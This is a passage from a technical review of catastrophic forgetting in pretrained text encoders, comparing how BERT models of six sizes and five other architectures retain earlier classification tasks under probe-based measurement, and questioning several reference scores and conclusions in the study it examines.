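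The class vectors barely turned, by less than 0.001 during a replay. The news cones rotated towards their class vectors, and the review cones rotated away from theirs. Both movements shrank from one replay to the next. The sign in the formula for the change in angle implies the opposite directions, but the accompanying text is clear. On the t-SNE maps, the area where news and reviews mix got smaller after each replay.

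Tao and colleagues suggest that alternating between old and new examples gradually moves the two tasks into different parts of a space with plenty of room for both. Some of the weakening may have a simpler cause. The store fills with reviews as training goes on, so a random draw of 300 would contain about 240 news stories at the first replay and only about 170 at the third.

It makes sense that most of the movement comes from the encoder, since many tiny changes across its layers can add up to a large change in the CLS vector. But ten batches also give a class vector very little time to move. About 940 batches of reviews separate one replay from the next, and Tao and colleagues didn't report how far the class vectors turned over that stretch. Their measurements are therefore compatible with the rival account of Zheng and colleagues, in which later training pushes the old class vectors out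 of position.

Replay may also leave the output layer misaligned. Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads collapse, features stay*, varied the amount of replay in image networks. A small store of old examples kept the old classes separable, but maintaining observed accuracy took a far larger one, and the gap between separability and accuracy closed only when they replayed nearly all the old data. They argue that a few stored examples form tight clusters, which many boundaries separate equally well, and that most of those boundaries are wrong for the full range of inputs. The gap was widest in networks where all tasks share one output layer, as they do on the BERT benchmark.

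### One pair of tasks, one model

The claim that old vectors land among the new ones rests on the t-SNE maps. Tao and colleagues had cones for both tasks but didn't publish the angles between the news cones and the review cones, which would have settled the question. In the image networks of Lanzillotta and colleagues, by contrast, the average vector of an old class soon had almost no component left in the directions that separate the current classes, once the networks moved to a new task without replay. It looked just like the average for a class the network had never trained on. In the two-dimensional example, the news stories would tip out of the plane. Observed accuracy collapses either way, but in this version the old and new inputs don't overlap, and one new output layer covering all the classes could recover all the lost accuracy. These networks trained for many passes until their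 error stopped falling, so BERT after one pass may be in a different state.

Classes can also overlap when the old vectors don't move. *Leveraging Hierarchical Taxonomies in Prompt-based Continual Learning* (2024) describes pretrained models that keep their representations of old inputs fixed, where new classes still came to overlap the old ones as the space filled up.

Some of the loss may come from features fading rather than moving. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, tracked features in a vision transformer as it trained on five image tasks. The features that mattered for earlier tasks mostly kept distinct directions but faded, meaning that the network encoded them more weakly. When they built an output layer to match the features' new positions, accuracy recovered on the first task but only marginally on the others. They call the result preliminary.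 BERT's encoder loses a fifth of its fine-tuning gain on the five-task benchmark. Similar fading could account for some of that loss, and the neighbour correlations would not reveal it.

The choice of tasks probably favors the theory too. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu, 2020) found that forgetting in image networks is greatest when two tasks are moderately similar. Masip and colleagues explain this with a simplified model, in which training on a new task leaves features alone if the new task doesn't activate them, and disturbs them most if it activates them but uses them differently. Topic and star-rating classification have fairly little in common. Yahoo is closer to AGNews, and it kept much less of its fine-tuning gain in the two orders where AGNews came later than in the order where only DBPedia followed. Reviews also came after Yahoo in both of those orders,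 so AGNews may not be the cause. Still, Yahoo followed by AGNews would be a much harder test of whether old classes stay apart.

Cones may describe some models better than others. *Reconsidering Degeneration of Token Embeddings with Definitions for Encoder-based Pre-trained Language Models* (2024) reports that fine-tuning squeezes the input vectors of tokens into a narrow cone in encoder-only models such as BERT, but leaves the shape of their distribution unchanged in BART, which pairs an encoder with a text generator. This finding concerns input vectors, not the CLS vectors the network outputs, so BART's classes might still form cones. Tao and colleagues fitted cones only to BERT-base, and only for classification. They excluded question answering because its answers depend on interactions between many token vectors.

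## Six sizes of BERT on the same five tasks

All the probe and cone results so far come from BERT-base, which has 110 million weights and might keep old tasks intact just because it has spare capacity. In an appendix, Tao and colleagues tested ten other pretrained models on the same task sequences, including five BERTs of other sizes. They conclude that the larger encoders keep earlier tasks "a little better". Their scores show a wide gap between the BERTs with up to 11 million weights and those with 29 million or more. Above 29 million the differences are small, and faulty reference scores explain part of them.

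### Eleven models, probed once

Tao and colleagues trained each model on the five text collections in all four orders, without replay, using the same settings and kind of output layer as for BERT-base. To save computing time, they stopped probing every 5,000 examples and probed only the final encoder, which gives 20 scores per model. They measured the pretrained and single-task references separately for each model, because models differ in how well they do a task even when trained on it alone. The other five models are roughly as large as BERT-base but differ in pretraining or architecture.

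Turc, Chang and colleagues (2019) pretrained the four smallest BERTs in *Well-Read Students Learn Better*, as part of a set of 24 compact versions for machines with little memory. These versions differ in number of layers and in width (the length of the vectors). The rest of the network scales with the width, with one attention head (a unit that computes its own mixture of the tokens) for every 64 numbers in a vector. The reference scores below are averages over the five tasks, in per cent.

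| Model | Layers | Width | Weights (millions) | Pretrained reference | Single-task reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 2 | 128 | 4.4 | 56.9 | 75.2 |
| BERT-mini | 4 | 256 | 11.3 | 62.1 | 76.8 |
| BERT-small | 4 | 512 | 29.1 | 66.9 | 75.9 |
| BERT-medium | 8 | 512 | 41.7 | 66.7 | 77.8 |
| BERT-base | 12 | 768 | 110.1 | 60.7 | 78.8 |
| BERT-large | 24 | 1,024 | 340 | 48.6 | 78.3 |

Tao and colleagues seem to be mistaken in calling the four small models distilled versions. Turc and colleagues pretrained them with BERT's own two objectives, on books and English Wikipedia, and used distillation only afterwards, as a separate step for one task at a time. Google's *BERT Miniatures*, the download page for the weights, also attributes them to the standard BERT recipe and recommends distillation only for fine-tuning. Distillation trains a small network to reproduce the predictions of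 a larger one, so if the small models had been pretrained that way, the comparison by size would also have been a comparison between two kinds of training.

### What each size loses

Tao and colleagues give the drop from the single-task reference for each score, but no averages or retained shares, so those in this section were calculated for this report from their table. The drops are in percentage points, averaged over all five tasks.

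| Model | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 | All orders | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 7.9 | 8.2 | 8.9 | 9.9 | 8.7 | 44% |
| BERT-mini | 7.7 | 6.6 | 7.0 | 9.3 | 7.6 | 38% |
| BERT-small | 2.8 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 2.3 | 67% |
| BERT-medium | 3.9 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 64% |
| BERT-base | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 80% |
| BERT-large | 1.2 | 1.2 | 3.5 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 91% |

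The retained share is the total gain that survived divided by the total gain from fine-tuning, counting only the 16 scores on earlier tasks. Separate ratios would be unreliable because fine-tuning adds less than two points to BERT-small and BERT-medium on DBPedia. For BERT-base, the pooled share is 80%, and the average of the separate ratios is 82%.

The clearest difference is between BERT-mini and BERT-small, whose average drops are 7.6 and 2.3 points, and it appears in every order. Tao and colleagues' statement that all the models score much better after the sequence than before any fine-tuning doesn't hold for the two smallest. BERT-tiny trained on DBPedia first in Order 2 and ended at 85.6% on that task, against 85.7% for the pretrained encoder and 98.7% after single-task training. BERT-mini finished the same order slightly below its pretrained reference on both DBPedia and Yahoo. In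 these cases a new output layer recovers none of the gain from fine-tuning, whereas BERT-base kept 98% of its DBPedia gain in the same position.

The trend is much less regular above BERT-mini. BERT-small drops less than BERT-medium in three of the four orders, and less on average than BERT-base, which has almost four times as many weights. In Order 3, the medium, base and large models all drop by about 3.5 points. Yelp came first in that order, and by the end BERT-large scored 55.4% on it, slightly below BERT-small's 55.7%.

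### Yahoo in Order 2

The large models seem to have a much greater advantage in retained share than in drop. The most striking case is Yahoo, which comes second in Order 2, before AGNews, Amazon and Yelp. Its retained share rises from about zero in BERT-mini to 93% in BERT-large.

| Model | Pretrained reference | Single-task reference | Probe accuracy at the end | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
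| BERT-tiny | 49.4 | 71.7 | 53.7 | 19% |
| BERT-mini | 54.7 | 72.6 | 54.2 | −3% |
| BERT-small | 61.0 | 73.4 | 64.2 | 26% |
| BERT-medium | 59.7 | 73.8 | 64.5 | 34% |
| BERT-base | 51.2 | 75.1 | 64.4 | 55% |
| BERT-large | 29.2 | 71.6 | 68.6 | 93% |

BERT-small, BERT-medium and BERT-base end within 0.3 points of one another in accuracy, but their retained shares are 26%, 34% and 55%. Nearly all of that difference comes from their probe accuracy before fine-tuning. A probe on the pretrained BERT-base is less accurate than one on the pretrained BERT-small, so BERT-base has more to gain from fine-tuning, and the same final accuracy gives it a higher retained share.

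BERT-large finishes about four points above the others, which is probably a real advantage. But its 93% retained share also depends on two odd references. With BERT-base's references in place of those two, the same final accuracy would give 73%.

### References that don't hold up

The pretrained references rise from BERT-tiny to BERT-small and then fall steeply. BERT-large scores lower than BERT-tiny on four of the five tasks, and it gets 29.2% on Yahoo, where guessing among ten topics would give 10%. BERT-large probably does encode topic information, but not in the CLS vector, which is a poor summary of a text before fine-tuning. The low scores could also come from a probe that stopped training too early.

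If the CLS vector is the problem, fine-tuning repairs it and so inflates the retained share, most of all for the largest models. One can roughly estimate the inflation by assuming that BERT-base and BERT-large hold at least as much as BERT-small before fine-tuning, and using BERT-small's pretrained references for them. Over all orders, the retained share would then be 71% instead of 80% for BERT-base and 78% instead of 91% for BERT-large, compared with 67% for BERT-small.

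Some single-task references look wrong too. BERT-large reached only 71.6% on Yahoo when it trained on Yahoo alone, just below BERT-tiny. A probe on BERT-large reached 75.8% in Order 1, which ends with Yahoo, and 74.1% in Order 4 after further training on DBPedia. A small excess over the single-task reference isn't surprising for the last task in an order, but an excess of four points suggests that the single-task run went badly. Devlin and colleagues sometimes found fine-tuning BERT-large unstable, so they restarted it several times and kept the best run. They had this trouble on small data sets, though, and 115,000 examples isn't small by their standards.

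Raising that one reference to 75.8% would increase BERT-large's average drop from 1.8 points to 2.7, almost the same as BERT-base's 2.8. So BERT-large's apparent lead on this measure could come almost entirely from one poor training run.

BERT-small has a similar problem with Amazon. Its single-task reference is 54.1%, below both BERT-tiny (55.9%) and BERT-mini (58.5%). After Order 2 its probe scored 58.4%, 4.3 points above the "upper bound". Yelp came after Amazon in that order and has the same star ratings, so the extra reviews may have helped, but no other BERT ended Order 2 above its Amazon reference. BERT-small's reference on AGNews is also lower than BERT-tiny's. BERT-small does not seem to be a weaker model in general, since Google lists average scores on GLUE, a standard collection of English-language tests, of 64.2 for tiny, 65.8 for mini, 71.2 for small and 73.5 for medium.

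If BERT-small's references on Amazon and AGNews lay halfway between those of BERT-mini and BERT-medium, its average drop would be 3.8 points instead of 2.3. With this correction and the one to BERT-large, the drops from BERT-small to BERT-large become 3.8, 3.3, 2.8 and 2.7 points. The drop now shrinks with size, as expected, but only by about one point for a twelvefold increase in weights.

Differences this small may be noise. Tao and colleagues report no spread for the eleven-model comparison. In their pilot experiment with BERT-base, the five-task average varied by ±0.4 to ±0.7 points. The average for Order 2 was 76.8% in the pilot and 75.9% in the appendix. Averaging over four orders should reduce the noise, though a bad single-task run affects all four. The gap of four to five points separating BERT-tiny and BERT-mini from the rest is too large to be noise.

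### Depth, width and training settings

Consecutive BERT sizes usually differ in both depth and width. BERT-base, for example, has more layers and wider vectors than BERT-medium. But two pairs differ in only one dimension: BERT-small has four layers like BERT-mini but is twice as wide, and BERT-medium has the same width as BERT-small but twice as many layers.

Doubling the width cut the average drop by more than five points, or by nearly four with BERT-small's repaired references. Doubling the depth raised the drop by one point, or lowered it by half a point with the repaired references. These results come from only one pair of models for each dimension, but they suggest that the small models forget because their vectors are short rather than because they have few layers. Turc and colleagues found that depth matters more than width for accuracy on a single task. On movie-review sentiment,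 their model with 6 layers and a width of 512 did much better than one with 2 layers and a width of 768, although the second has slightly more weights.

Part of the benefit of width may come from the probe. A Yahoo probe has 1,280 weights on BERT-tiny and 10,240 on BERT-large, and a longer input vector gives it more directions along which to separate the classes. Comparison with the pretrained model controls for this only in part, since the extra directions may help the probe more after fine-tuning than before. The 24 compact models cover every combination of four widths and six depths, and all are public, so running the sequences on all of them would be a straightforward way to separate the effects of width and depth.

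Tao and colleagues trained every size with the settings they had used for BERT-base, which also complicates the comparison. For each GLUE task, Google chose the best of several batch sizes and of four learning rates between 0.00003 and 0.0003, and trained its miniatures for four passes over the data. The same learning rate can be too low for BERT-tiny to learn a task fully but high enough to move BERT-large far from its pretrained state. The learning rate affects both the references and the amount of forgetting.

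### An independent test with separate output layers

A second experiment on the same five collections supports a modest advantage for large models. *An Empirical Investigation of the Role of Pre-training in Lifelong Learning* (Mehta, Patil and colleagues, 2021) used the same four task orders and added a fifth. The tests were task-incremental, with a separate output layer for each task, and measured observed accuracy without new probes. Forgetting is the average drop in accuracy on an earlier task by the end of the sequence, and the ± figures show the spread over the five orders.

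| Model | Weights (millions) | Accuracy just after training on each task | Accuracy at the end | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 66 | 77.7 | 64.3 | 16.7 ± 5.7 |
| BERT-base | 110 | 78.4 | 67.6 | 13.6 ± 3.4 |
| BERT-large | 336 | 79.2 | 71.0 | 10.2 ± 2.5 |

Forgetting falls steadily with size, and the drop at each step is about as large as the variation between task orders. All three models trained on the same orders, so they share some of that variation, and the comparison between them is probably more reliable than the ± figures suggest. The smallest model, DistilBERT, is weaker evidence because, unlike the miniatures, it learned from a larger model during pretraining. Its difference from BERT-base may reflect more than size.

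BERT-large also learned the five tasks better than BERT-base here, by 0.8 points, and the spread of these scores was 0.1 or less. In Tao and colleagues' table, BERT-large is half a point worse on average. Raising its Yahoo reference there to 75.8% would bring its average to 79.2%, the figure Mehta and colleagues found, which is further reason to think the Yahoo run failed.

The two experiments measure different losses. In Mehta and colleagues' setup, the output layer for news stops changing when training on news ends, and the task label rules out confusion with other tasks. The 13.6 points that BERT-base loses must therefore come from changes in the encoder's vectors, which no longer fit the old output layer. Tao and colleagues refit that layer with probes and find a loss of only 3.6 points on earlier tasks. For BERT-large, the two losses are 10.2 and 2.6 points. The gaps are approximate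 because the learning rates and some of the task orders differ, but they suggest that size helps more with keeping the vectors compatible with the old output layer (3.4 points) than with keeping the classes separable (0.9 points, and less with a better Yahoo reference).

The advantage disappears on a longer sequence of tasks. Mehta and colleagues trained the same models on 15 varied tasks, from judging whether a sentence is grammatical to detecting emotions in tweets, with at most 14,000 training examples each. Forgetting was 18.8 points for DistilBERT, 19.2 for BERT-base and 23.4 for BERT-large. BERT-large had more accuracy to lose, averaging 75.7% just after each task against 70.8% for BERT-base, and it still finished about one point ahead. Mehta and colleagues conclude that extra capacity helps up to a point, after which the quality of pretraining matters more. For models that generate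 text, *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) likewise finds that size affects forgetting, but less than replay does.

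## RoBERTa, ELECTRA, XLNet, BART and GPT-2 on the same five tasks

The other five models in the appendix by Tao and colleagues are about as large as BERT-base, so they show how much encoders of one size can differ. The task sequences and probes are the same as for the six BERTs. XLNet ends about one point below its single-task reference on average and ELECTRA more than four, a wider gap than any between BERT-small and BERT-large. Tao and colleagues conclude that all the models keep old tasks about equally well and that differences in architecture make "no obvious contributions", but their scores differ more than that. The direction of attention probably explains little of these differences, and it is unclear what does, because most of the models differ from BERT in several ways at once.

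### How the models differ from BERT

RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was trained differently. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) concluded that BERT was undertrained, so they pretrained for longer on 160 GB of text instead of 16 GB, with batches of 8,000 sequences instead of 256. Nearly half of the text is news, which may help with AGNews. They dropped the next-sentence task because removing it did not hurt performance, and masked a new random set of tokens each time a passage was repeated. They also enlarged the vocabulary from 30,000 tokens to 50,000, which adds about 15 million weights to the base model.

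ELECTRA has BERT's architecture too, but it learns from a different exercise. A small helper network fills about 15% of the positions in a text with plausible guesses, and the main network has to detect which tokens are replacements. In "the pilot landed the plane", the helper might turn "landed" into "boarded". If *h* is the main network's final vector for a token and *w* a trained row of weights, the estimated probability that the token is original is

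$$D = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-w \cdot h)}$$

The helper model is discarded after pretraining. Clark, Luong and colleagues (2020) argue in *ELECTRA* that a model learns more from each text with this method than by filling in blanks, because every token provides a training signal, not just the masked 15%. Their model averaged 85.1 on the GLUE tests, against 82.2 for BERT-base, with the same size, data and computing budget.

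XLNet predicts the tokens of a text one at a time in a random order. The text itself keeps its normal order, and only the order of prediction changes. If *z* is a random ordering of the positions, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\sum_{t} \log p\left(x_{z_t} \mid x_{z_1}, \ldots, x_{z_{t-1}}\right)\right]$$

so each token is predicted from whichever tokens came before it in that ordering, on either side of it in the text. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *XLNet*, illustrate the difference from BERT with the phrase "New York is a city". With the first two words blanked out, BERT guesses "New" and "York" independently from "is a city". XLNet might guess "New" first and then use it to guess "York". To train this way, the network computes two vectors for each position, one that includes the token there and one that leaves it out, since otherwise it could simply copy the answer. XLNet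 also encodes distances between tokens where BERT encodes absolute positions, and it can carry over vectors from the preceding stretch of a long document.

The base BART model has a six-layer encoder, which reads a corrupted text with attention in both directions, and a six-layer decoder, which writes out the original from left to right while also attending to the encoder's output. The most successful of the many forms of corruption replaces a span of several tokens with a single mask token, so the model must also work out how many are missing. In *BART*, Lewis, Liu and colleagues (2019) classify a text by feeding it to both the encoder and the decoder and using the vector of an extra token at the end. The base model has roughly 10% more weights than the equivalent BERT model.

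GPT-2 has the simplest pretraining task, predicting the next token. Each token's vector can draw only on that token and earlier ones, so only the last token's vector can draw on the whole text. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019) evaluates GPT-2 models of several sizes on reading comprehension, translation, summarisation and question answering without fine-tuning.

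### Attention during fine-tuning

The attention that matters for forgetting is the kind a model uses while it trains on the five tasks, which can differ from the kind it used in pretraining. XLNet is the clearest case. It uses two-vector attention only in pretraining. Yang and colleagues drop the second set of vectors for fine-tuning, which leaves ordinary attention in both directions with a different treatment of position. *A Mutual Information Maximization Perspective of Language Representation Learning* (2019) describes XLNet's pretraining as BERT's fill-in-the-blank task with randomly chosen limits on attention. On that view, the permuted order is more a feature of the training task than of the network. XLNet's ability to carry over vectors from earlier text probably didn't matter either, because Tao and colleagues cut every input to 128 tokens.

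| Model | Attention during fine-tuning | Pretraining task | Pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Both directions | Fill in blanks, judge whether sentences are consecutive | Books and Wikipedia, 16 GB |
| RoBERTa | Both directions | Fill in blanks | 160 GB, including news and web pages |
| ELECTRA | Both directions | Detect replaced tokens | As BERT, or about ten times more for the "Base++" version |
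| XLNet | Both directions, relative positions | Predict tokens in random order | As BERT in the base-size tests, about ten times more for the large model |
| BART | Both directions in six layers, leftward in six | Repair damaged text | Books and Wikipedia in the base-size tests, 160 GB for the large model |
| GPT-2 | Leftward | Predict the next token | Web pages linked from Reddit |

Four of the six models use attention in both directions throughout the experiment, and only GPT-2 uses leftward attention in every layer, so the models differ less in attention than a reader might expect from their names.

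The models in this comparison were pretrained in very different ways, some of them undocumented. Clark and colleagues trained two base-sized ELECTRAs, one on BERT's text and a stronger one on XLNet's larger collection. Tao and colleagues downloaded their weights from a public platform and do not specify which ELECTRA they used. If they used the first, ELECTRA differs from BERT almost only in its pretraining task. If they used the second, it was also trained on far more text and for many more steps. The original papers leave similar doubts about what text the base versions of XLNet and BART were trained on.

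### What each model loses

The drops below are in percentage points from the single-task reference, averaged over the five tasks.

| Model | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 | All orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLNet | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| BART | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| RoBERTa | 1.8 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| GPT-2 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| BERT-base | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
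| ELECTRA | 4.5 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 4.2 |

Tao and colleagues list BERT-base, GPT-2, BART and XLNet as models with a similar ability to keep old tasks. Their average drops range from 1.0 to 2.8 points, and XLNet loses less than BERT-base in every task order, by 1.8 points on average. In the same appendix, BERT-large's average drop is only 1.0 points smaller than BERT-base's, and the difference almost disappears once its failed Yahoo run is corrected. Yet they attribute part of the ability to retain old tasks to scale and no obvious part to architecture. For models of BERT-base's size and above, their table fits the opposite conclusion at least as well.

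Noise is unlikely to explain why XLNet and BART lose less than BERT-base, or why ELECTRA loses more. These differences hold in all four task orders, and BERT-base's five-task average varied by less than a point between runs in the pilot. The single-task references look sound this time, since the six averages all lie between 78.4% and 79.5%. The results for RoBERTa and GPT-2 are less certain, because both do better than BERT-base in three orders and worse in the fourth.

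The claim is better supported if it is limited to attention. BERT-base, RoBERTa and ELECTRA share an attention design, yet their drops are 2.8, 2.0 and 4.2 points. That range of more than two points compares with about three across all six models. GPT-2, whose attention differs most from the others, has the same average drop as RoBERTa, and BART, which uses leftward attention in half its layers, has one of the smallest drops. Any effect of leftward attention on forgetting in these tasks is smaller than the effect of whatever separates RoBERTa from ELECTRA.

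However, GPT-2 reads only leftward, and this matters little in topic and star-rating classification because the last token's vector can draw on the whole text. Marking an answer in a passage would be harder for GPT-2, because a token's vector then has to reflect words that come after it. Tao and colleagues tried the other models only on classification, so they didn't test the direction of attention where it is most likely to matter.

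### GPT-2 or BART?

The ranking also depends on the measure of forgetting. On Yahoo in Order 2, where the BERTs differ most, GPT-2 ends 3.8 points below its single-task reference and BART ends 5.5 points below, so GPT-2 loses less in absolute terms. But a probe on the untouched GPT-2 already scores 66.3%, and fine-tuning adds only 8 points, of which GPT-2 keeps 53%. The untouched BART scores 47.7%, and fine-tuning adds 27 points, of which BART keeps 80%. BART therefore keeps a much larger share of its gain, although its final probe accuracy is about a point lower (69.6% against 70.5%).

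The same thing happens across all the tasks. The first three columns below are averages over the five tasks, and the last pools the 16 scores on earlier tasks, as in the comparison of BERT sizes.

| Model | Pretrained reference | Probe accuracy at the end | Single-task reference | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLNet | 70.5 | 78.0 | 79.0 | 84% |
| BART | 59.6 | 77.8 | 79.1 | 92% |
| RoBERTa | 63.3 | 77.3 | 79.3 | 84% |
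| GPT-2 | 69.3 | 76.4 | 78.4 | 73% |
| BERT-base | 60.7 | 76.0 | 78.8 | 80% |
| ELECTRA | 58.5 | 75.3 | 79.5 | 74% |

GPT-2 moves from fourth place to last, and BART overtakes XLNet. RoBERTa ties with XLNet on retained share although its drop is twice as large. *Does the Adam Optimizer Amplify Catastrophic Forgetting* reports the same problem in forgetting research generally, finding that switching between four reasonable metrics can dramatically change a study's conclusions. Observed accuracy, which Tao and colleagues don't give for these models, could produce yet another order.

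ELECTRA has the highest single-task average of the six models and the lowest accuracy at the end of the sequence. How much fine-tuning has to change the model doesn't seem to explain why ELECTRA forgets more. Its pretrained reference is the lowest, but BART starts only a point higher, gains almost as much, and keeps 92% of that gain.

Another possible cause is the learning rate, because Tao and colleagues trained every model with the settings they had used for BERT-base. Clark and colleagues recommend training each ELECTRA layer at 0.8 times the rate of the layer above it, so the bottom of the twelve layers learns at less than a tenth of the top layer's rate. With a single rate for all layers, training on a new task may disturb ELECTRA's lower layers more than its designers intended. Nobody seems to have checked whether this accounts for its losses.

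### Which vector does the probe use?

Much of the disagreement between the measures comes from the pretrained references, which range from 58.5% to 70.5%. These references depend on which token's vector the probe receives. Tao and colleagues say they used the CLS vector for BERT, but do not say which vector they used for the other models.

The GPT-2 probe can't have used the first token's vector. GPT-2 attends only leftward, so that vector depends on the first token alone, which isn't enough to sort news stories with the 89.6% accuracy the probe reaches on the untouched model. The probe must have used a later token, most likely the last, or an average over several. The last token is a natural choice because GPT-2's pretraining makes its vector hold information that helps predict what comes next, including the topic. In BERT, only the next-sentence task shapes the CLS vector, and RoBERTa and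 ELECTRA dropped that task. For BART, using the decoder's last token would follow Lewis and colleagues' method, but BART software could also return the encoder's vectors, and the choice might change BART's pretrained reference accuracy by many points.

So GPT-2's reference may be high only because the probe was in a better place. If so, the other models' retained shares are inflated, as those of the larger BERTs probably are.

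Using GPT-2's pretrained references for every model gives a rough idea of how much this matters. It assumes that all six encoders hold as much before fine-tuning as GPT-2 does. The retained shares become 86% for XLNet, 84% for BART, 75% for RoBERTa, 73% for GPT-2, 64% for BERT-base and 49% for ELECTRA, the same ranking as for the average drop. The assumption is crude, but the result shows that GPT-2's last place in the earlier table depends on its strong start. For Yahoo in Order 2, BART's share would fall from 80% to 37%, below GPT-2's 53%.

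Comparing the models on the star-rating tasks, Amazon and Yelp, mostly avoids the difficulty, because the six untouched encoders score within nine points of one another there, compared with a 24-point spread on Yahoo. The table covers the seven star-rating scores for earlier tasks.

| Model | Average drop on star ratings | Retained share on star ratings |
|---|---|---|
| XLNet | 1.6 | 87% |
| BART | 1.8 | 91% |
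| RoBERTa | 3.2 | 84% |
| BERT-base | 3.9 | 80% |
| GPT-2 | 3.9 | 73% |
| ELECTRA | 6.1 | 60% |

Here the two measures nearly agree. On both, BART and XLNet do best and ELECTRA does worst, and the gaps are large. GPT-2 drops exactly as much as BERT-base, so its advantage in the overall average comes entirely from the topic tasks, where its pretrained vectors were already good. This is probably the fairest comparison the data allow, although in every order, training on Amazon or Yelp refreshes the other's labels.

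### Changing one thing at a time

Separating the effects of architecture and pretraining would require models that differ in just one respect. Researchers have built such models, but only to compare accuracy on individual tasks.

Lewis and colleagues trained base-sized models on the same data with the same code, varying the pretraining task and the attention it requires. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, a left-to-right model scored 80.1%, a fill-in-the-blank model 83.5%, a permuted model 83.7% and BART 84.0%. On question answering from Wikipedia passages, the left-to-right model scored 76.7 and the fill-in-the-blank model 90.0. The permuted model did worse than the published XLNet, and Lewis and colleagues attributed the gap partly to leaving out XLNet's relative positions and its memory of earlier text.

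Yang and colleagues changed the network first and then the pretraining task, training only on books and Wikipedia. The scores are medians of five runs.

| Model | MNLI | Movie-review sentiment | Question answering (SQuAD 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 84.3 | 92.8 | 76.3 |
| XLNet's network with BERT's kind of pretraining task | 84.9 | 92.6 | 79.6 |
| XLNet-base | 85.6 | 93.4 | 81.0 |

The new network made little difference to classification and a larger one to question answering, and the new pretraining task added a little on all three. These results don't measure forgetting, since a model can be better at a task and still forget it faster, as ELECTRA does. Running the five-task sequence on the three models in this table could show whether XLNet's small drop comes from its treatment of position, its pretraining task or the much larger body of text that its published versions may have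 used.

### Convolutional against recurrent networks

Before anyone compared pretrained transformers in this way, Arora and colleagues found that architecture had a large effect on forgetting. In 2019 they trained small networks from scratch on four tasks in turn: classifying questions by type, telling subjective from objective sentences, rating sentiment and judging grammaticality. Each task had its own output layer.

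They thought an absolute drop in accuracy a poor measure, because the tasks differ so much in difficulty. Instead they scaled each score so that always guessing the most common class counts as 0 and the best published result counts as 1, and then divided the drop by the scaled score just after training on the task. The best published result cancels out, which leaves

$$F = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{end}}}{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{guess}}}$$

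where the three values of *A* are the accuracy just after training on the task, the accuracy at the end of the sequence, and the accuracy of always guessing the most common class. A value of 1 means that the network has fallen back to guessing. This is much like one minus the retained share, with guessing in place of the pretrained encoder as the starting point.

Summed over the sequence, the lowest forgetting was 0.71 for the convolutional network and 1.52 for the recurrent one. The last task contributes nothing to the sum, so on average the convolutional network lost about a quarter of what it had learned on each of the first three tasks, and the recurrent network lost about half. Arora and colleagues attribute part of the difference to max-pooling, which keeps only each filter's strongest response to a text. Training then adjusts only the parts that produced those responses, and different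 tasks can use different parts. Replacing max-pooling with averaging raised the convolutional network's forgetting from 0.71 to 0.97, still well below the recurrent network's 1.52.

With three layers instead of one, the convolutional network lost its advantage and forgot as much as the recurrent one or more. It also lost its advantage when both networks read frozen word vectors from ELMo, a pretrained recurrent model. Forgetting was then 0.58 for the recurrent network and 0.63 for the convolutional one, each with 400 hidden units. When ELMo trained along with the rest, the figures rose to 2.57 and 1.46, so the choice of network mattered more when the pretrained weights also changed.

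Little of this applies to the six pretrained models, which are all stacks of similar transformer layers without max-pooling. But it does show that architecture can strongly affect forgetting, and the small effect of attention direction among the transformers was found only within a narrow family of designs.

### Newer encoders

No comparable probing experiment seems to exist for newer encoders such as ModernBERT, a 2024 redesign of BERT that uses a different attention scheme and accepts much longer texts. Its changes remain in place during fine-tuning, unlike XLNet's two-vector attention, so it would be a better test of whether attention design matters. One of the nearest recent studies, *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026), probes encoders after sequential training. It mainly compares full fine-tuning with a method that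 freezes the pretrained weights, and it isn't designed to rank encoder designs.

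## Five models compared by accuracy on many small tasks

In probe measurements on the five-collection benchmark, XLNet lost less than BERT-base, with RoBERTa and GPT-2 in between. Wu and colleagues compared ALBERT, BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa and XLNet by observed accuracy and found a quite different order. On their easiest data set, BERT scores 51% after fifteen tasks, XLNet 37%, GPT-2 32% and ALBERT 15%. They conclude that the models differ little overall and that BERT is the most robust, but their table supports only a weaker version of each claim.

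### Ten classes at a time

The study uses three data sets with far more classes than the news and review collections:

- CLINC150 contains short requests that a digital assistant might receive. The task is to identify the intent, such as checking a bank balance, and there are 150 intents with 100 examples each.
- MAVEN is a collection for event detection with 47,921 examples of 163 types of event, such as an attack or an election.
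- WebRED is for relation extraction, which asks how two things named in a text are connected (one person founded a company, say). It has 31,441 examples of 243 relations.

CLINC150 is balanced, but in MAVEN and WebRED a few classes are very common and the rarest have only 15 examples. Wu and colleagues used at most 1,000 examples per class.

They divided each data set at random into tasks of ten classes, giving 15 tasks from CLINC150, about 16 from MAVEN and about 24 from WebRED. Each model, with a linear output layer on top, trained on the tasks one after another. A CLINC150 task has at most a thousand training texts, whereas the probing experiments used a few collections of 115,000 each.

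The score is the model's accuracy at the end of the sequence, averaged over all tasks, including the last one, which it has just learned.

### ALBERT's one layer, used twelve times

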